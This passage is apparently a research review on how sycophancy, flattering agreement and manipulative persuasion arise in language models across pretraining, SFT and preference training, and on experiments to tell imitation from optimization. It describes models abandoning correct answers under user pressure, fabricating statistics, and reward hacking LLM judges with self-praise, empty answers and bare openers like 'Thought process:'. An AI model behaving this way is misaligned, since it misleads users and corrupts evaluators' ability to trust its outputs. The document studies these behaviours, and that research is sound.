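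But in base models, the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which makes no claim about the right answer, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement, so a good part of that effect isn't deference to anyone. In three of the families, the weight of a professor's or user's opinion increased several-fold after pretraining. The ranking of the sources may come from web text, but in these families much of the strength of their influence came later.

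The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered, writing "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without offering a reason or another answer. The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers, and almost never dropped the ones they held most firmly. Finished assistants abandoned more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6 and 52 percent of their firmest ones. This tendency to abandon correct answers was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3 it was strongest at that stage and preference training reduced it, whereas in Olmo 2 it grew at every stage.

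Naming an alternative had a larger effect. The remark "I think the answer is B" changed 12 to 52 percent of the trained models' correct answers when it came before the question, and 61 to 100 percent when it came as a reply. Olmo 2 changed even its most confident answers every time. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the remark as evidence should change its answer less often when it is more confident. Qwen2.5's assistant showed that pattern, changing about a quarter of its most confident answers, so post-training does not always produce full compliance.

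### How much a model yields, and on which questions

The largest of these studies, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), covers 741 checkpoints from 30 families or branches of open models, including 504 saved during pretraining. Each test begins with a short moral account, such as one in which the narrator puts peanuts in a friend's cookies "because he is deathly allergic to nuts". The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, making it "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another. The user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The study measures yielding by how much more often the verdict changes after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

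In most families, the models already yielded to contrary opinions before post-training, but the timing varied. K2-Horizon yielded from the first available checkpoint. In Apertus, a Swiss model, a contrary opinion raised the chance that the model changed its verdict by only 10 percentage points in the base model and by 27 after SFT. In Olmo 3, the effect jumped from 24 to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when the developers introduced instruction data. Later training raised or lowered the effect, with a median change of 11 points between the base model and the finished one.

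The jump in Olmo 3 may have occurred mainly because the instruction data taught the model how conversations work, including that an assistant who hears an objection usually gives in. At the end of the first pretraining stage, the model changed its verdict 46 percent of the time even after the neutral remark, so it was hardly treating the first verdict as its own. The jump doesn't necessarily mean that the model became more eager to please, since its agreement with opinions stated in a single message barely changed over the same period.

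Two checkpoints can have the same average even if they yield on different questions. A base model might yield on 100 of 200 questions and the finished assistant on the other 100. Huang and Cai therefore tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicts which questions the finished model yields on, after accounting for how each verdict changes without pressure. They measured the share of the remaining prediction error that the earlier checkpoint's pattern removes. The median was 3 percent for base models. SFT checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 removed 39 to 89 percent, and DPO checkpoints in most recipes removed 78 to 97 percent.

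Comparing models that share a base is more informative than comparing a finished model with its DPO checkpoint, which is expected to resemble it because little training separates them. For Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model, its own DPO checkpoint removed 85 percent of the remaining error, while another assistant built from the same Llama base removed 19 percent. Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant also started from that base, but they responded differently to a contrary opinion on the peanut story. It raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12 to 94 percent in Hermes 3 and from 49 to 60 percent in Meta's assistant.

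Pretraining can therefore make a model generally inclined to yield without determining when a particular assistant will do so. The pattern carried over much better when developers skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning directly to the Olmo 3 base. In five such models, the base removed between 33 and 94 percent of the remaining error. SFT seems to replace much of the earlier pattern. However, developers rewarded those five models on tasks such as mathematics and code, so the result is only weak evidence of what a reward for approval would have preserved.

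### Why the measurements disagree

Base models are hard to test fairly because they continue text and don't reliably respond as an assistant would. When Yang and colleagues asked for one-word verdicts on the at-fault posts, the Olmo 3 base model absolved the poster 99.7 percent of the time and the SmolLM3 base model 0.2 percent. Each model repeated one label almost regardless of the post's content. On the open-ended ELEPHANT questions, only 15 to 48 percent of the base models' answers were coherent and relevant. Yao and colleagues had to leave the Olmo 2 base model out of their conversations because it stopped answering with a letter.

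Studies also differ in what they count as giving way. Yao and colleagues found that base models largely kept their answers under a bare objection, while Huang and Cai found that most model families already yielded before post-training. Yao and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own. Huang and Cai used moral judgments where a change of mind can be reasonable, and they wrote the first verdict for the model, which may not have produced that verdict itself. Their main measure also used an objection that named the opposite verdict. A base model could easily keep a factual answer it produced itself but abandon a moral verdict that someone else wrote.

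Firmness explains some of the other conflicts, but not all. It would make a finished assistant switch answers less often than its base model under the same influence. Yet *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models generally give in much less than assistants to cues such as a casual hint or a faked earlier answer. Greater firmness can't explain that difference, so the assistants must have responded more strongly to those cues, perhaps because some of the cues imitate a conversation.

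The measured rise in sycophancy between the same two checkpoints depends on the kind of objection used in the test. On SycEval, Olmo 3's score rose only from 60.5 to 63.8 percent between SFT and DPO, but *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, published in August 2026, reports a rise from 12 to 32 percent. Its test used factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first, followed by objections such as "That's wrong! Try again", which named no other answer. SycEval's objections always named one, often with invented support. The SFT checkpoint already gave in to most of them, so SycEval may miss a new tendency to give in when a user only expresses displeasure.

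By contrast, the August study, Yang and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues all found that Tülu 3 gave way less after the DPO stage, though the decline was sometimes slight. So the effect of preference training differs between recipes as well as between tests.

### Sycophancy from neutral preference data

The August study traced Olmo 3's increase largely to how the developers made their preference pairs. For about half the pairs, they used an answer from Qwen3-32B as the preferred one and an answer from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one. Nobody judged the answers, because the developers assumed the larger model would usually do better. But the larger model was also 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to drop a correct answer under pressure.

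Almost none of the pairs resemble that behaviour. Only 4 percent of the examples had more than one exchange, and just 11 of about 260,000 involved a user correcting a fact. A model judge found agreement with the user in 5.9 percent of the preferred answers and 6.4 percent of the rejected ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false belief, it was preferred only 10.6 percent of the time. Judged by these examples, the reward gap for sycophancy was close to zero or negative.

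To check that the choice of teachers was responsible, the researchers trained 15 students on pairs written by different combinations of models. The more sycophantic the preferred model was relative to the rejected one, the more sycophantic the student became. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy explained 76 percent of the variation between students. With the original Qwen pair, the student gave way 35 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6 percent.

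The mathematics of DPO suggests why this can happen. If model C writes every preferred answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is log(p_C(y)/p_R(y)), the difference in how likely the two models are to write an answer. Putting this into the ideal solution for RLHF gives

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · (p_C(y|x)/p_R(y|x))^(1/β)

The student moves towards whatever distinguishes C from R. If it generalizes this difference to conversations that the data didn't cover, it will also pick up C's habit of giving way. The student's odds of giving way roughly quadrupled, but this increase was far smaller than the gap between the teachers.

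SFT on the preferred answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that contrast preferred with rejected answers had at least as large an effect as DPO. Replacing Tülu 3's preference data with pairs from the same two Qwen models also more than doubled the model's sycophancy, although its original preference training had slightly reduced it.

The researchers removed up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had flagged as responsible, with little effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), which uses the same test, also failed to locate the signal in the data and reports that removing 30,000 pairs helped only slightly. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to reproduce the full increase, so the influence seems to be spread thinly across the dataset.

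SmolLM3 may be an exception. Judging by the dataset's name, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the answers in one of its two preference datasets, yet the model's SycEval score fell from 53.4 to 48.0 percent during preference training. However, those answer pairs trained the model's reasoning mode, and Yang and colleagues tested it with that mode off.

The finding doesn't fit any of the accounts neatly. The behaviour grew during preference optimization, but no evaluator had rewarded it, so the increase doesn't show that people or judges like sycophancy. The student was in effect imitating another assistant, but it learned from a contrast between answers and had no example of the behaviour to copy. The selection account and the covariance theory both need the reward gap on the prompts where the tactic occurs. A gap measured on preference data that lack such prompts can indicate the wrong direction.

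### Who wrote the demonstrations

Flattery that first appears at SFT probably came from the demonstrations, but preference-trained assistants may have written those demonstrations. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such assistants wrote much of the SFT data for their three models, and their published dataset lists show how much.

| Model | SFT examples | Sources with model-written answers include | Sources with human-written answers include |
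|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 1.44 million | Five sets answered by Qwen3-32B; OpenHermes 2.5 | None evident from the names |
| Olmo 3 | 2.15 million | Tülu 3's synthetic "persona" tasks; WildChat | OpenAssistant, Aya |
| Tülu 3 | 0.94 million | "Persona" tasks; WildChat | No Robots, OpenAssistant, Aya |

WildChat consists of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Volunteers wrote Aya, a multilingual collection, but Qwen3-32B generated the answers in SmolLM3's version.

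The problem remains even if we look only at base models. The instructions and reasoning in Olmo 3's mid-training data include Tülu 3's SFT examples and text from Gemini and other models. Huang and Cai observed a sudden rise in yielding when mid-training began. Recent web crawls also contain a growing amount of assistant-written text. Older base models would be a cleaner test of what models learn from people's writing, and Perez and colleagues and nostalgebraist disagreed about those models.

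Emotional validation rose sharply at SFT from a rate close to the human one, which fits this explanation well. The sycophancy scores of individual datasets also support it. In Tülu 3, the three human-written collections scored between −0.020 and −0.010, against an average of +0.014 for all SFT data, and in Olmo 3 the human-written sets were also below average. But mathematics problems scored highest on this same measure, and Yang and colleagues warn that human writing differs from model writing in style as well.

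This evidence doesn't prove that a reward created the flattery in GPT-4o and Qwen3. Their developers may have first trained them on flattering demonstrations, some written by people asked to be polite and encouraging. Those data are private, so outsiders can't trace the flattery to its origin.

Instruction tuning of PaLM partly tests whether SFT can increase sycophancy without answers from a preference-trained model. Its data came mostly from academic datasets and date from 2022, before developers relied heavily on chatbots' answers. Agreement with users' opinions still rose sharply, so SFT can increase this form of sycophancy without such answers. However, the model only had to choose between two options. No comparable experiment has measured whether SFT on purely human-written answers also produces the emotional validation found in current assistants.

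## Observations that would tell the explanations apart

The checkpoint studies could not control each developer's text, demonstrations and rewards, which often changed together. Researchers who run the training themselves can change one at a time, and the three accounts then predict different results. In the table, the imitation and optimization columns show what each account predicts if the other process contributes nothing.

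| Observation | Imitation | Optimization | Selection | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Already close to the final rate | Any rate, even near zero | Above zero, but below the final rate | Imitation against the other two |
| Stronger optimization (smaller β) | No change | Rises if the tactic pays | Rises from the base rate, faster for a larger reward gap | Imitation against the other two |
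| Reward for approval instead of accuracy | No change | Rises to a level set by the reward | Rises to a level set by the reward and the base rate | Imitation against the other two |
| Rhetoric removed from the training text | Tactic declines | Just as common after approval training | Starts lower and ends lower | Optimization against the other two |
| Evaluators with different blind spots | Same tactics for all of them | A different tactic for each | A different tactic for each, common ones first | All three |
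| Tactics with no human precedent | Absent | Common if they pay | Common only if training can reach them in rewarded steps | Imitation against the other two |
| Wording resembles human writing | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Nothing** |
| Model can use the tactic on request | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Nothing** |
| Finished assistant uses the tactic | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Nothing** |

The last three rows can't distinguish the three accounts because all of them predict those observations. Human-sounding rhetoric is consistent with optimization as well as copying, since an optimizer also starts from a model trained on human text. Most of the other rows separate one account from the other two. For example, an increase in manipulative tactics under a reward for approval rules out pure imitation but fits both optimization and selection. The best way to tell optimization and selection apart is to vary the text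 and the reward in the same experiment.

### Varying the text and the reward together

The experiment needs two models pretrained from scratch, one on an ordinary corpus and the other on the same corpus after passages that use the tactic have been filtered out and replaced with neutral text of similar kinds. Both models then learn from the same demonstrations, which don't contain the tactic. The researchers measure each model's base rate of the tactic, then make two copies of each model. They train one copy on the approval of evaluators who have little time, and the other on the verdicts of evaluators who check every claim. The prompts, β and the number of training steps stay the same.

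Both rewards should depend partly on how well the answer is argued, unlike the reward in Wen and colleagues' reading control.

The figures below are invented. They show how often a model's answers cite a made-up study.

| Invented example | Full text | Filtered text |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 2% | 0.2% |
| After training for checked accuracy | 2% | 0.2% |
| After training for approval | 40% | 6% |

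Approval training raised the rate from 2 to 40 percent in the full-text model and from 0.2 to about 6 percent in the filtered model. But it multiplied the odds by nearly the same factor, about 33 in the first and 32 in the second. Both are shifts of about 3.5 in log-odds, as the selection account predicts if the reward gap is the same for both models. Pure optimization predicts a rate of about 40 percent in both, which would require multiplying the filtered model's odds by more than 300. Pure copying predicts that the rates would stay at 2 and 0.2 percent whatever the reward.

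This comparison works only if the optimization is moderate. With β a third as large, the same rule would give the tactic a rate of 99.9 percent with full text and 98.6 percent with filtered text, so selection and pure optimization would predict almost the same result.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) ran something like the approval half of this experiment in a puzzle world. They wrote the whole pretraining corpus, nine million games in which a player tries a key on a locked chest and should switch to another tool if the key keeps failing. They varied how often the corpus showed the switch, then rewarded the models for winning. When the switch appeared in one in 23 relevant decisions, 21 of 30 runs learned it. When it appeared in one in 232 or less often, none of 90 runs learned it, and the models switched less than before, although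 switching would have increased their reward. At the one-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four or eight times as much training.

If a tactic stays rare in the filtered condition, the reason may only be that training was too short. The average can also mislead, because most runs learned the switch for every puzzle rule or for none. If persuasion training behaves similarly, an average of 6 percent could mean one run in seven reached 40 percent and the rest stayed at 0.2 percent. Researchers would need many runs per condition and should report each one. However, the puzzles were pass-or-fail, and a reward model that scores every answer might produce a more gradual change.

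Pretraining small models is practical. Graf and colleagues pretrained their largest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, in about nine hours on four servers. It is unclear whether a model that small can argue well enough to fool anyone.

### Problems with the filtered text

A filter that removes invented statistics will probably also remove many honest arguments. The filtered model would then argue worse in general, and its fabrications would win less approval. A lower final rate of fabrication might therefore reflect this loss of skill rather than the removal of the tactic itself. Researchers can check this by comparing how well the two models argue for true claims and measuring the reward gap separately in each.

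Filtering could also remove too little, since honest persuasion left in the corpus may be enough to bring the tactic back. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on benign persuasive text also made it attempt persuasion more often on harmful topics. That experiment measured attempts to persuade, not dishonest tactics, but it suggests that persuasion can generalize well beyond the training examples. Filtering individual tokens is a narrower approach, but *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which planted unwanted traits in post-training data, found it less reliable for broad, diffuse traits.

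Recent web text also contains a good deal of model output, so a model trained on it could copy a tactic that earlier assistants learned from a reward. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026, 24 percent of crawlable pages contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. Crawls from before 2022 avoid most of this text but leave out recent events.

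The difference between the two corpora may also fade before reward training begins. Graf and colleagues saw most of the effect of their planted text disappear during SFT, and in *Alignment Pretraining* the gap between filtered and unfiltered models largely vanished after post-training. Researchers must therefore measure the base rate just before reward training. If the two versions already behave alike by then, the experiment can't separate selection from optimization.

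The demonstrations in the two-by-two experiment need as much care as the web text, because persuasive demonstrations could restore what the filter removed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that supervised training on persuasive arguments made an 8-billion-parameter model moderately better at changing attitudes, while preference optimization produced no measurable further gain. This favours copying as a source of persuasive skill, though the study measured attitude change and not the tactics behind it.

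### Counting a rare tactic before training

A test that takes much less compute is to sample the starting model thousands of times on the reward-training prompts and compare how often it uses the tactic with how often the finished assistant does.

Measuring the rate of a rare tactic takes many samples. If a tactic appears in none of 10,000 answers, its rate is probably below 0.03 percent. If the true rate is 0.2 percent, 4,000 answers will contain about eight examples, and the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Estimating that rate to within a fifth takes about 50,000 answers.

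Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, reduce the sampling needed by repeatedly shifting samples towards partial answers that look likely to end in the rare event. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from a small test to as many as a thousand times more queries. Searching for a prompt that produces the tactic once is no substitute, because finding one failure is different from estimating its probability (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026).

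Weak prompting can make the test uninformative for base models. Given only a question, a base model may continue with more questions instead of answering, so never observing the tactic would mean little. Researchers can put a few sample dialogues before the question, but the samples must not contain the tactic, and the result should hold across several sets of samples. SFT models answer more reliably, but their rate of using the tactic is harder to interpret because preference-trained assistants may have written the demonstrations they were trained on.

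Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, sampled a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and looked for 14 kinds of empty answer that can fool automated judges, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim to be correct. The base rate was very low, with only 19 of 174,760 answers falling into any of these categories. When they trained the model against a vulnerable judge without first raising the rate of such answers, it exploited none of the loopholes in three runs.

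### Evaluators with planted weaknesses

If reward shapes the tactics, copies of one model trained with different evaluators should learn different tactics. Researchers could make one evaluator trust statistics too much, another trust named experts too much, and a third too easily swayed by praise. Pure imitation predicts the same mix of tactics in every copy. Optimization and selection both predict that each copy will exploit its own evaluator's weakness, but selection also predicts that tactics the model already uses will spread sooner than rare ones that are rewarded equally. Williams and colleagues came close to this test with simulated users, when a single model learned to treat gullible users differently from the rest.

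Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately introduced the weaknesses. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction-following and health questions, with a language model as judge. In each run, they added a fixed bonus to the judge's score if the answer contained one chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a certain format. Self-praise counts as a manipulative tactic here because the model can praise an answer whether or not it is good.

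The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. In the other two, it never learned to add blessings to instruction-following answers or to use the required format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those settings. The number of training steps the model needed to exploit a bonus also varied widely. On instruction-following tasks, it needed about 116 steps for the bonus on particular words and about 478 for the bonus on self-praise. These results fit the selection account, but Wang and colleagues did not set how often each feature appeared at the start of training.

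Lyu and colleagues inserted 14 kinds of empty answer into the fine-tuning data at different rates, then trained the resulting models against seven judges with different natural weaknesses. In 12 of the 36 main runs, one kind of empty answer took over. To predict which kind would take over first, they multiplied how often the starting model produced each kind by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. The kind with the highest product took over first in all 12 runs. Predictions based only on the judge's acceptance rate were right in six runs, and those based only on the starting rate were right in two.

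In six further runs, the researchers planted only two kinds of answer, chosen so that the more common one was accepted less readily. The product of base rate and acceptance rate again correctly predicted which kind would spread in every run. This is the most direct experimental support so far for the idea that base rate and reward jointly determine what spreads. But the experiment involved crude tricks on mathematics problems, and the researchers raised the base rate by fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that web text would have the same effect.

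The result of such a test can depend on when the model is examined. In three of four runs where the more common answer won first, the answer that the judge accepted more often had replaced it by the end of training. Someone who examined only the final model would have concluded that the evaluator's weakness alone mattered. Easy questions can also hide the effect, because a trick brings little advantage when honest answers usually succeed. Lyu and colleagues saw loopholes spread on hard problems, which the untrained model solved about 17 percent of the time, but never on problems it solved 76 percent of the time.

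### Tactics without a human precedent

A tactic that no person uses would be strong evidence against pure imitation. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the model's answers collapsed into short openers such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", with no reasoning after them. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, consistently rewarded these openers. People use these words, but they don't try to win an argument by announcing a solution and then stopping, so the judge's weakness must explain why the model did.

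An unprecedented tactic counts against selection only if training could not have reached it gradually. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by varying how probable a film quotation was before training. When the reward required the exact quotation, a model that initially produced it about 3.5 percent of the time learned it, but a smaller model that started at 0.5 percent did not. When the reward gave partial credit for similar strings, a model could learn a quotation that had almost no probability at the start. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) likewise argues that it matters whether the behaviour is within the starting model's reach, and that reward creates new behaviour only when combined with something that extends this reach, such as search or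 new information.

Showing that a tactic has no precedent is difficult, because researchers have to search the whole training corpus for it, including paraphrases. Ruling out precedent also gets harder over time. Published papers now describe the "Thought process:" trick, so a model trained on recent web text may have learned it from them.

### Measuring frequency at several values of β

Training copies of a model at several values of β gives a more precise test than a single comparison. Suppose a tactic starts at 2 percent and has a constant reward gap of 1. Under the log-odds rule, it should reach about 5 percent with β at 1, 13 percent at 0.5, and 53 percent at 0.25. Plotting log-odds against 1/β gives a straight line whose slope is the reward gap. A model that starts at 0.2 percent should produce a parallel line below it. Pure optimization would instead bring both models to the same frequency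 at each β, and pure imitation would make both lines flat.

Researchers can predict how often selection alone would produce the tactic without training a model. They sample many answers to each prompt from the starting model, score them, and weight each answer by exp(reward/β). The predicted frequency is the weighted share of answers that use the tactic. If the trained model uses the tactic far more often, training must have done something else, such as making the tactic more effective or spreading it to prompts where it doesn't increase the reward.

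Both methods become unreliable under strong optimization. When β is small, a handful of answers receive nearly all the weight, so the estimate depends on which answers were sampled. The reward gap also varies between answers, and Shapira and colleagues proved that a few very high scores can bend the line or reverse its direction. Stopping training early will also make the slope look too shallow. A curved line is therefore weak evidence against selection unless the weighted samples predicted a straight one.

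The test also requires measuring the reward gap separately from the tactic's spread. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* comes close to doing this. It reports how strongly each of 42 strategies was associated with the juror's final belief across 8,800 simulated courtroom arguments, after adjusting for the case, the model and the type of prompt. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure to believe had some of the strongest associations, and they were also the strategies that training increased most. Logical appeals had a positive association too. But some of the prompts told the models which strategies to use, so the associations may differ from the reward gaps in arguments the models write without such instructions.

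### Judges that share the evaluators' biases

In that courtroom study, the same language model played the juror and labelled the strategies. If the model mistakes a certain style for solid evidence, arguments in that style will persuade the juror without being labelled coercive. The model might instead label any forceful argument coercive, which would create a spurious association between persuasion and coercion.

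Every test that relies on a model to count tactics has the problem that this model may favor the same features the trained model learned to exploit. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model that learned to praise its own answers fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, it scored 10.5, slightly above its original 10.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may also favor the exploited features.

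Using a second model helps only if it has different weaknesses, and models trained on similar data may not. The trained model's own judgments are no more reliable, since later versions of the persuader in the courtroom study were worse at recognizing the same fabricated claims as false. This is much less of a problem for tactics that anyone can check, for example by comparing a quotation with its source or looking up whether a study exists. Paltering can't be checked this way, so measuring it would take human labellers who know the subject, and earlier labellers hardly agreed with one another.

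### Tracing outputs to training data

Training-data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if a particular training example were removed or given more weight. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two main approaches. Influence functions and related methods estimate this change from the model's gradients, which measure how a small change to its parameters would affect each prediction. The other approach is to retrain models on many random subsets of the data and compare the results.

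If training-data attribution worked well, it could test the accounts on an existing assistant. Suppose the assistant invented a statistic. Imitation predicts that the most influential training examples would be advertisements, articles and demonstrations that use statistics in the same way. Optimization predicts that they would be preference pairs in which the preferred answer contained such a statistic. Selection predicts both, because the model would have learned how to write the statistic from the text and to do so often from the preferences.

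Current methods are not reliable enough for this. In a controlled evaluation on pretraining data, *Under the Influence* (2026) found that the examples ranked as influential were relevant on average but did not always contain the property in question. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the examples. Influence is even harder to measure when the data is redundant, as it is for rhetoric. So many documents contain "studies show" that deleting any one of them would change almost nothing, even if the model learned the phrase entirely from the web.

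A habit can also come from many training examples that never display it, as the sycophancy did in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. An attribution method failed to find the source of that sycophancy, although it had previously eliminated 63 percent of a different unwanted behaviour by removing only 30,000 examples. A failed search for the source of a tactic is therefore not evidence that the data didn't cause it.

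Attribution methods can point to different training examples, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick the method that supports the conclusion they want. Researchers should therefore choose a method before seeing the results. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) emphasizes that attribution is about causal influence, which similar wording in the corpus doesn't establish. The decisive check is to retrain the model without the suspected examples, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar.

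Planting a marker in the pretraining text would be easier than tracing a habit back to its source. Researchers could invent a research institute, cite it in a few hundred persuasive documents in the pretraining corpus, and count how often the model cites it before and after training for approval. Any citation of the institute must have come from those documents. If researchers also trained a second copy of the model for accuracy, any difference in how often the two copies cite the institute must have come from the reward. This would show where the model got one invented source, but the model could still learn the wider habit of inventing sources from somewhere else.
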